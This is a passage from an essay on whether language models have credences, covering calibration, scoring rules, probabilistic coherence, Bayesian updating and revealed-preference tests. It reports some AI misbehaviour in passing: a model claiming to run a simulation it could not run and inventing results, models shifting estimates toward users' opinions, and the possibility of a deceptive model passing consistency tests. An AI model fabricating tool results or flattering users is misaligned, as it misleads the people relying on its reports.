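Keeling and Street object that even if a model has a credence, it is a matter of chance whether the model reports it correctly. A model that answers "95%" might have answered "80%" if sampled again. They then consider the reply that the distribution of many reports may still indicate the credence. If a model reports its confidence a hundred times and nearly all the reports fall between 93% and 97%, it seems plausible that the model is about 95% sure. People's reports vary in a similar way.

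Single reports are in fact moderately consistent. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence in the same answers in two separate runs and found a correlation of 0.63. If the rest of the variation is independent noise, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average of *k* reports:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

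With $\rho_1 = 0.63$, the reliability is 0.87 for four reports and 0.94 for ten.

But averaging can't remove an error that all the reports share. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four reports from Qwen3-32B, the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.661 to 0.678. The calibration error stayed about the same (0.235 for one report and 0.238 for the average), because the averaged reports were about as overconfident overall as single reports.

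They also used the output probabilities of the digits in a single reply to approximate an average over all possible reports. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is always 5. The average report is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85, or 93. On each set of texts, this method produced at least 630 different values, whereas the model's written reports used no more than 12. When used to decide which answers to reject, it worked about as well as averaging four reports. But it again relies on output probabilities, which depend on temperature and post-training.

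We can therefore use many reports to learn what confidence the model tends to state but, as with repeated answers, we still need a reason to think that this tendency reflects its credence.

### Imitating a calibrated person

A model could learn from people what to say about its confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, "not how often they are right when they do". But even good calibration could come from imitation, as Lin and colleagues noted in 2022. Suppose a model's training data includes a film critic who is right 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. If the model copies both her answers and her percentages, its stated confidence will be as well calibrated as hers, whatever its own credences are.

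Lin and colleagues replied that imitation would fail wherever a model's abilities differ from people's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at simple multiplication, so copying human confidence would have made it badly overconfident in arithmetic. But after training, it remained moderately calibrated on new kinds of problems. Its stated confidence also didn't depend only on obvious signs of difficulty. It predicted the model's success better than a formula based on features such as the number of digits and the type of operation, although the difference was small on one of the two test sets.

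This is good evidence against imitation of people, but the training method allows another explanation. The confidence label for each answer was GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. If GPT-3's credence in that answer was 0.99, the training would have taught it to report a much lower number. An outside observer who had studied GPT-3's record could give the same well-calibrated percentages without knowing any of its credences.

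One way to test whether a model is assessing its present knowledge is to change what it knows. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven open-weight models on factual questions and checked whether their self-assessments changed to match. They measured self-assessment as the output probability of "yes" when a model was asked whether it could answer a question correctly. All seven models became more accurate, but in six of them the self-assessment became worse at telling questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, while the probability that an answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. Further training on self-assessment raised that probability to 0.79, so the model already had information that its earlier self-assessments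 didn't reflect.

A model's stated confidence can also change with the wording of an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gave five open-weight models answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence on average than an alternative name for the same thing. Across all the questions, they gave the standard correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. These models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a number that depends so much on the choice of name is a poor measure of confidence in a proposition.

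### Paying people to report honestly

People can misstate their confidence too, so economists and psychologists sometimes pay for accurate reports. The usual method is a scoring rule, which sets a penalty according to the reported probability and what actually happens. Under the Brier score, someone who reports a probability *r* pays a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if the proposition is true and $r^2$ if it is false. If the person's credence is *p*, the penalty they expect is

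$$E(r) = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $r^2 - 2pr + p$, which we can rewrite as

$$E(r) = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is never negative and is zero only when $r = p$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the person reports exactly their credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 0.7, but about 0.27 if they report 0.95.

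A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and many natural alternatives don't have it. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the truth, it would be $1-r$ when the claim is true and $r$ when it is false. The expected penalty for someone with credence $p$ would then be $p + r(1-2p)$. When $p$ is above 0.5, this falls as $r$ rises, so the best report would always be 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a version of the Brier score that pays a dollar minus the penalty. They note that it works for someone who wants as much money as possible on average. The person must also already have a credence, which the payment gives them a reason to reveal.

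### Can anyone pay a model?

Herrmann and Levinstein object that this method doesn't carry over to language models. We can promise to pay a model according to its Brier score, but it can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

A researcher could still describe the scoring rule in the prompt and ask the model to get the best score it can, but this works only if the model tries to score well. If the model follows instructions that faithfully, the researcher could presumably just ask for its credence. Describing the rule would help mainly if the model would otherwise misunderstand what sort of number the researcher wanted.

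Training offers a better answer, because a training algorithm makes highly rewarded replies more likely whether or not the model cares about the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects the resulting models to be overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead trains a model to give an answer and a confidence *q*, and combines a reward for the answer with a proper scoring rule for the confidence. With the Brier score, the reward is

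$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. To maximise it, the model has to choose the answer most likely to be right and state exactly how likely that is. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same reward by averaging over every level of risk that a user might accept, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

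In training, however, the reward depends on whether answers are right, so *p* is the success rate for answers of a given kind. It is not a credence, as it is for a person who chooses a report to minimise their expected penalty and has to rely on their own credence to do so. *ConfTuner* (2025), which applies a Brier penalty directly to the tokens that express confidence, states that its target is the true probability of being correct.

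If a model has a credence of 0.95 in answers of which only 70% are right, training on the Brier score will push its stated confidence towards 70%, whether or not its credence falls too. Training therefore overcomes the objection that a model can't be paid, but it produces a good forecast of the model's success, which may not be an honest report of its credence.

### How well calibrated current models are

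On at least one test, the best recent models state their confidence about as accurately as a person. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, asked each question three times, and requested an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of the results. Lower Brier scores and calibration errors are better.

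| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

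Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, even though all of them were right more than half the time. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had twice the calibration error. Newer models weren't always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

The prompt didn't mention the Brier score, so the score measured the reports without giving the models a reason to be honest. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually reported 25%, though they were right considerably more often than that. They may have classified the question as a guess and repeated the number the prompt assigned to guesses. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the reported probabilities may partly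 reflect the prompt and a tendency to follow instructions.

Models seem to be worse at predicting whether they can do a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most gave higher estimates for tasks they could do than for those they couldn't. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell as general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

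In another experiment, ten models worked on longer programming tasks and estimated their chance of success after each step. As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Experience of failure helped some models when they had to decide whether to accept a series of paid tasks, half of which they could do, but even after eight tasks all of them still predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, which suggests that the estimates at least partly reflected their credences. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

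### Stated confidence and output probability on the same questions

Researchers have often asked whether stated confidence or output probability better predicts whether an answer is right, since both can do so. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". For ChatGPT, this label matched whether the answer was right 53% of the time. A cut-off on the output probabilities of the answer's tokens matched 67% of the time, but the researchers had to choose the cut-off using questions whose answers they knew. The two signals were only weakly related on individual questions, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38.

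Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can change whether token probabilities or stated confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They fixed each model's answer and stated confidence, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probabilities. The table gives averages over 20 comparisons, from five models and four sets of questions. The last column shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

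| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Output probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Output probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than output probability did when the researchers used the bare question, but worse when they used the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 comparisons, which measure did better depended on the prompt, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The average output probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

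*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that the output probabilities of an answer accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence within a run. Part of the difference is expected, because the probability of an answer's tokens also depends on how many other ways the model has of wording it. If a model says "95%" about an answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.15, the mismatch doesn't by itself show that the model is misreporting an inner confidence.

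## Must a model's credences obey the laws of probability?

Suppose a model puts the chance that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* at 70% and, in another conversation, puts the chance that he didn't at 50%. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing who directed the film, because the two figures should add up to 100%. Philosophers call credences coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Researchers can test coherence using only a model's replies and no answer key, even on forecasts and matters of opinion. It is less clear what passing or failing the test shows about the model's credences.

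### The rules and the Dutch book

Most tests rely on a few rules. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. A conjunction such as "it will be rainy and cold" can't be more probable than either of its parts. Two descriptions of the same event have the same probability. Bayes' rule determines how probabilities change with new evidence.

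The best-known argument for obeying these rules treats credences as prices for bets. At the prices set by the model's credences, a one-dollar ticket on Fincher is worth 70 cents and a one-dollar ticket against him is worth 50 cents. Anyone who buys both pays $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. Someone who never bets, like the Zen monk, can't lose money this way, so the argument may not show that everyone ought to be coherent. But researchers can still use imaginary bets to find inconsistencies.

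Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar staked at the model's prices. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader who bought the two separate bets and sold the combined one, with a third of a dollar on each bet, would make about 1.1 cents whatever the share price did.

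One study asked 15 models about 14 possible events for each of 100 combinations of a share and a date, with each question in a separate session. The average profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's credences ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whereas rounding could produce at most 0.00005. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but their Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's incoherence ten times worse. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a model that looks coherent on 14 questions may not be coherent on 30.

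### Incoherent reports from a coherent source

An early study, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the errors follow a pattern. They asked GPT-4 and three other models of that time about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these were

$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

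$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

When people make such judgements, sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones, like $Z_1$, average about zero. Sums with one extra added term, like $Z_3$, are positive, and sums with two extra are about twice as large. The models' answers showed the same pattern, although larger models deviated less. Something seems to add a constant amount to every judgement, which cancels out only when equal numbers of terms are added and subtracted.

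Psychologists have an explanation for this that doesn't require incoherent credences. In a theory called the Bayesian Sampler, a person judges how likely an event is by drawing a few examples from memory or imagination and counting how many include the event. Because a few examples are weak evidence, the person then moves the estimate towards one half. If the underlying credence is *p*, the number of examples is *N*, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards one half, the average report is

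$$r = \frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,p + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With eight examples and $\beta = 1$, this gives $r = 0.8p + 0.1$. Suppose a model reports this way and has the following credences about a directing prize that only one person can win.

| Proposition | Credence | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Fincher will win | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Coppola will win | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| One of them will win | 0.60 | 0.58 |
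| Neither will win | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The credences are coherent, since 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, but the reports are incoherent, since 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68 and the report for "one of them" is 0.58. A trader could guarantee a profit of 0.033 per dollar staked, about 16 times the average for GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator who concluded from this incoherence that the model had no real beliefs about the prize would be wrong. The evaluator might also miss the problem by testing only negations, because the reports for "one of them" and "neither" add up to 1.

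If the same straight-line formula applied to every question, we could use the incoherence to correct the reports. The excess of 0.10 in the sum is the constant in the formula. Since reports for a proposition and its negation add up to 1, the multiplier must be 0.8, so a report of 0.34 corrects to 0.30. But this assumes that the reports come from a coherent source, which the pattern of errors doesn't establish. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern with larger deviations. Their data also fit a rival theory in which random noise corrupts the examples.

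Random variation between replies can also make a model look incoherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) estimated how much of the incoherence this variation explains. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked separately whether a given label applied and whether it did not. For Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. They also asked every question twice, and the variation between repeats would account for a difference only about a fifth as large. Averaging many replies would therefore leave most of Jev's incoherence in place.

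The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B was tested on the same questions in two ways. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" missed that total by 0.293 on average, usually by falling short, and in 196 of 480 pairs they favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Its stated probabilities missed by 0.122, and their total was on average slightly above 1. If the model has one set of credences about these items, at least one of the two methods distorts them.

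### Separate conversations and a single dialogue

Asking a model related questions in separate conversations tests whether its answers come from a common source, because it can't see its earlier answers as it could in a single conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tried both separate and single conversations with 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets paired a question with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same question, and ten covered six thresholds, each harder to reach than the last.

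When questions were asked in separate conversations, the three models tested broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date at 35% and the chance of neither at 88%. When the questions were asked in a single dialogue, Gemini broke a rule in only 10% of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B in one set out of 30.

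Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. The single-dialogue result supports the claim about ability. A model that has just answered "0.35" can subtract it from 1, and a model working through increasingly hard thresholds only has to avoid raising its figure. Its answers will then agree with its earlier ones, whatever its credence was when it gave the first.

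The evidence that there is no common representation is weaker. The researchers counted any deviation as a violation, so Gemma failed for giving the blockade 15% and its negation 80%, a total only five points short of 100%. They also sampled answers with some randomness. Some questions they treated as equivalent weren't quite the same, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. A 20-point reversal like the one about Donbass is harder to dismiss, but only repeated answers would show whether it was typical or due to chance.

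### Updating on evidence

A credence should also respond properly to evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in pretrained models from five families. In one case a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare ($c_1$) or Austen ($c_2$), and the evidence *x* is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. Bayes' rule requires that

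$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the remark moved the model's odds, and the right side is how far it should have moved them, given the probability the model assigns to the remark from each kind of reader. For each of 6,460 cases, the researchers computed every term from output probabilities in separate runs.

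The correlation between actual and required updates rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, the match between actual and required updates was strongly related to size (a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). But every model updated too little. If the remark is four times as likely from an Austen reader, the odds on Austen should quadruple, whereas at the average rate for the largest Qwen model they would only about double. The correlation between actual and required updates doesn't measure this shortfall, because a model whose updates were always half the required size, on the logarithmic scale, would still score 1.

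Irrelevant evidence should not change a model's confidence in an answer. In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions was 0.85 without a passage. A relevant passage raised it to 0.94, as it should have, but an irrelevant passage lowered it from 0.85 to 0.71.

More recent models can do much better when they reason first. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and told the models how likely each measurement was for each family. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and exactly the correct figures with it. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation it could not run and made up the results. When it could run Python, its answers were close to correct.

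Since the prompt supplied all the probabilities, this test shows that a model can calculate with Bayes' rule but doesn't reveal what it believes. A version of Twenty Questions came closer to revealing the model's beliefs, because the researchers calculated the required update from the model's own judgements of how likely each animal was to get a "yes". With reasoning, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

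### Drift without new evidence

A model's probabilities can also change when nobody tells it anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the text before the next. The answers give the model no new information about the world. Its probabilities may still move up or down by chance, but they shouldn't move in a direction that we could predict. If $\theta_n$ is the model's distribution over the options after *n* answers, the requirement is

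$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{the first } n \text{ answers}] = \theta_n$$

Llama 3.1 8B violated it. On a common-sense question, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers started the list with five answers they had sampled separately.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief state that it doesn't reach straight away. Their accuracy figures count against this, at least for lists without such a start. On a set of common-sense questions, the distribution from these longer runs favoured the right answer only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when they asked the model once. A model might settle because it has begun to copy the pattern of its earlier answers, which would make the result stable whether or not it reflected a belief about the question.

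### When the user has an opinion

A user's opinion is a harder case, because it may be evidence. If a user who has followed a negotiation expects a deal, a model may be right to raise its estimate of the chance of one. In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each question. One contained no opinion, one attributed an opinion to a person with a common first name, and one presented the same opinion as the user's own. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country.

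They measured the change in log-odds when the opinion became the user's instead of the third person's. All six pretrained models in this comparison moved significantly towards the user's opinion, by between 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. The smallest shift would raise an estimate of 50% to about 52%, and the largest would raise it to about 76%. This is good evidence of flattery if the user and the third person are equally well informed. A model might reasonably give more weight to a user who is describing their own situation, but that could hardly justify a shift as large as Llama's on questions about general morality.

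When a model had adjusted its estimate too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion often made the model more coherent by pushing the estimate closer to the one Bayes' rule required. Atwell and colleagues describe this as right for the wrong reason. So a rise in coherence doesn't guarantee that the reports have come closer to the model's credences. The shift also doesn't show whether the user changed the model's credence or only its report.

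### Consistency among neighbouring facts

Beliefs also fit together in ways that the laws of probability don't capture. Someone who knows that the mathematician Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union often knows other things about his career. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts on average, and scored models on how often they correctly answered questions about both a fact and its related facts.

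The researchers began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less for facts with well-known neighbours. In one test of pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% for roughly the third of these facts with the highest neighbour scores, and by 28.8% for those with the lowest. The researchers found similar gaps in three other models.

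This gives some support to Hofweber and colleagues' idea that a stronger belief should be harder to dislodge, and repeated sampling alone would have missed the difference. But even a strong belief can reasonably give way to contrary evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in Viana, and three independent informants name someone else. If each is three times as likely to do so when Viana is the wrong answer as when Viana is the right one, Bayes' rule reduces the credence to 0.25. The neighbour score also counts only correct answers, so unlike the other tests it needs an answer key, and a model with consistent but false beliefs about Viana's career would score badly.

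### Why coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient

People often break the laws of probability, and we still say they have beliefs. They sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, and when they judge three or more possibilities of which exactly one must be true, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. Full coherence is also an impossible standard, because it requires certainty about every truth of logic and mathematics. Someone who is 60% confident that 7,919 is prime falls short, because 7,919 is prime and coherence requires a credence of 1. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests beliefs elicited from models, allows that a decision maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities.

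A system can also be coherent without having any beliefs. A spreadsheet that stores 0.7 in one cell and calculates 1 minus that cell in another will never fail the negation test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 passes this test almost perfectly, but a model could do so by learning to make its answers add up. A model that answers as an inhabitant of a consistent fictional world could pass every test while its own credences were quite different. Even if a system has credences, coherence isn't enough to identify them. If a model's credence in Fincher is 0.9 and it reports 0.6 for Fincher and 0.4 against, its reports are coherent, but each differs from its actual credence by 30 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar add that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Proposals that require a network's internal states to be coherent therefore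 set other requirements for those states too.

### What a failure establishes

If a model's answers are incoherent, they can't all be accurate reports of a single, unchanging, coherent set of credences. The model may have misreported its credences, its credences may have changed between questions, or it may have understood the questions differently from the researcher. Its credences may also be incoherent themselves, or it may have none. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by repeating the questions, rewording them and comparing several ways of measuring a probability, but the answers are a poor guide to decisions whichever explanation is right.

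A failure also sets a minimum for the size of the error. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit equals the distance from the reports to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance is the largest change to any single report. In the example of the directing prize, the profit was 0.033, so at least one report is off by 0.033 or more if the credences are coherent. The reports for Fincher and Coppola were in fact off by 0.04. For Mistral Small 3.2, the average profit was 0.199, so whatever coherent credences we attribute to the model, at least one of its 14 answers about a typical share misses them by about 20 percentage points.

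## Can choices reveal a credence when we do not know what the model wants?

Suppose a model says it is 60% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, then turns down a bet that pays $2 if he did and costs $1 if he didn't. At a credence of 0.6, the bet gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 80 cents, on average. If the model wants as much money as possible on average, it would take the bet at any credence above one third, so its credence can't be 0.6. But its credence could be 0.6 if it minds losing a dollar more than three times as much as it likes winning one. Either the report or the assumption that the model maximizes its average winnings is wrong, and the refusal doesn't show which.

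A model's choices can provide evidence about its credences beyond the percentages it states, because a model that has only learned to make those percentages add up won't necessarily act on them. But a choice depends on desires as well as credences, and nobody has an independent measure of what a language model wants, or knows whether it wants anything.

### Ramsey's coin and Savage's theorem

People's desires can't be observed directly either, but in 1926 Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure a person's desires and credences together from her preferences alone. His method starts with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she would rather have a holiday in Italy than a weekend at home. If she doesn't care whether she gets Italy on heads and home on tails or the other way round, her credence in heads must be one half, since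 otherwise she would want Italy on the likelier outcome.

We can then use the coin to measure how much she values other things. If a week in Wales seems to her exactly as good as tossing the coin for Italy or home, its value is halfway between theirs, or 0.5 if we set Italy at 1 and home at 0. Further comparisons fill in the rest of the scale. If she is indifferent between something worth 0.7 and a ticket that gives her Italy if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and home if he didn't, her credence that he directed it is 0.7.

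Savage's theorem of 1954, on which behaviourists about credence rely, builds on this idea. It is a representation theorem, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines as a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a probability measure together with a utility function, can rationalise it. Savage's axioms concern someone who can rank every possible act, where an act specifies what she gets in each way the world might be. The main ones are these:

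- Her ranking covers every pair of acts and never goes round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same result whenever it rains, changing that shared result doesn't change which of them she prefers.
- She ranks prizes in the same order whatever turns out to be true.
- Which of two propositions she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Savage also needed a technical condition, which holds if the agent can imagine a long enough series of coin tosses. Under these conditions, her preferences determine a single set of credences and a scale of values.

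A language model is unlikely to meet these conditions in full. It would have to rank far more acts than anyone could describe in prompts, and its rankings would have to be stable, but it may choose differently when someone repeats the question.

### One pattern of choices, two credences

Some choices fit two different credences equally well. Imagine two models that decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Model A has a credence of 0.5 that the patient is ill and regards a missed illness as twice as bad as a needless referral. Model B has a credence of 2/3 and regards the two mistakes as equally bad. Each compares the expected harm of not referring with the expected harm of referring:

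$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5 \times 2}{0.5 \times 1} = 2 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{2/3 \times 1}{1/3 \times 1} = 2$$

Both refer the patient. If a researcher makes needless referrals five times as bad, both ratios fall to 0.4 and neither model refers.

The researcher could distinguish the two with a prize that is worth the same to the model whether or not the patient is ill. Model A would be indifferent between the two bets, while model B would bet on illness. Savage's theorem singles out one set of credences only if prizes keep their value in this way. For people, money usually comes close. It isn't clear what prize would work for a model, which can't receive money.

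The bet on Fincher has the same ambiguity. If the model weights a one-dollar loss *k* times as heavily as a one-dollar gain, it will refuse the bet at any credence below *k*/(*k* + 2).

| Weight on a lost dollar (*k*) | Refuses at credences below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.67 |

A further bet can narrow this down. Suppose we also offer $2 if Fincher did not direct the film, at a cost of $1 if he did. If the model has coherent credences and cares only about its average winnings, it will take at least one of the bets, because its credences in a proposition and its negation can't both be below one third. If it refuses both, it probably dislikes losses or won't gamble at all. If it won't gamble at all, we can't infer anything about its credence from its refusals.

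Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could rationalise any behaviour, so researchers need to restrict the preferences they consider, as with quasi-beliefs. They can look for patterns that must hold for a wide class of preferences, or state the preferences in the prompt and hope that the model adopts them.

### Conditions that hold whatever the model wants

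*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026, originally titled *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*) tests whether any stable preferences could make a model's reports consistent with its choices, and does not try to discover what the model wants.

Let *p* be the model's credence that a patient has a certain disease. Let *u*(*a*, 1) be how much it values taking action *a* if the disease is present, and *u*(*a*, 0) if it is absent. The expected value of the action is

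$$v_a(p) = p\,u(a,1) + (1-p)\,u(a,0)$$

An ideal agent would always take the action with the highest expected value. Since models don't choose so consistently, Yamin and colleagues use a "perturbed utility maximiser", which picks a probability $q_a$ for each action so as to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,v_a(p) - C(q)$$

Here *C* penalizes putting all the probability on one action. With a common choice of *C*, an agent that values one of two actions one unit more than the other takes the higher-valued action 73% of the time. The values *u* and the penalty *C* are unknown, but they must be the same for every patient.

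If the model's reported probability *r* really is its credence, its choices have to meet two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same report, the choice carries no further information about who is ill:

$$P(a \mid r, \theta) = P(a \mid r)$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Take all the patients for whom a model reports 30%. Some of them are ill, but the model should diagnose the disease equally often in the ill and the healthy. If it does so for 60% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones, its choices are drawing on information that its reports leave out.

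This holds for any fixed preferences because *p* is the only thing in the formula that varies from patient to patient, so it determines the probabilities of the actions. It also holds for an agent that avoids risk or exaggerates small probabilities, as long as those distortions depend only on *p*. But it could fail, even for an agent that reports its credences accurately, if the agent's preferences varied between patients, for instance if it gave more weight to missing a disease in children.

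Meeting this condition proves nothing by itself. An agent that reports a random number and then acts at random will meet it, because neither its report nor its action depends on the patient.

The other condition is monotonicity, which means that choices should move in one direction as the report rises. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$, which is how much better action *a* is when the disease is present, and let *m*(*p*) be the average of $d_a$ over the actions, weighted by how often the model takes them at credence *p*. Now take two credences, *p* and a higher one *p*′. At *p*, the probabilities the agent chose do at least as well as those it chose at *p*′, and at *p*′ the reverse is true. When we add these two inequalities, the penalties cancel, leaving

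$$(p' - p)\,\bigl(m(p') - m(p)\bigr) \ge 0$$

so *m* can't fall as the credence rises. If there are only two actions, the model should diagnose the disease more and more often as its reports rise. With perverse preferences it could do so less and less often, but it should never do first one and then the other. Since the researchers don't know the values $d_a$, they look for any that would make *m* rise.

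Yamin and colleagues prove that a set of reports and choices meets both conditions exactly when an agent of roughly this kind, with the reports as its credences, could have produced them. But they treat a pass as a failure to refute the reports, not as proof that the model believes them. A skilfully deceptive model could pass, and so could one whose choices never vary, because a flat line doesn't fall.

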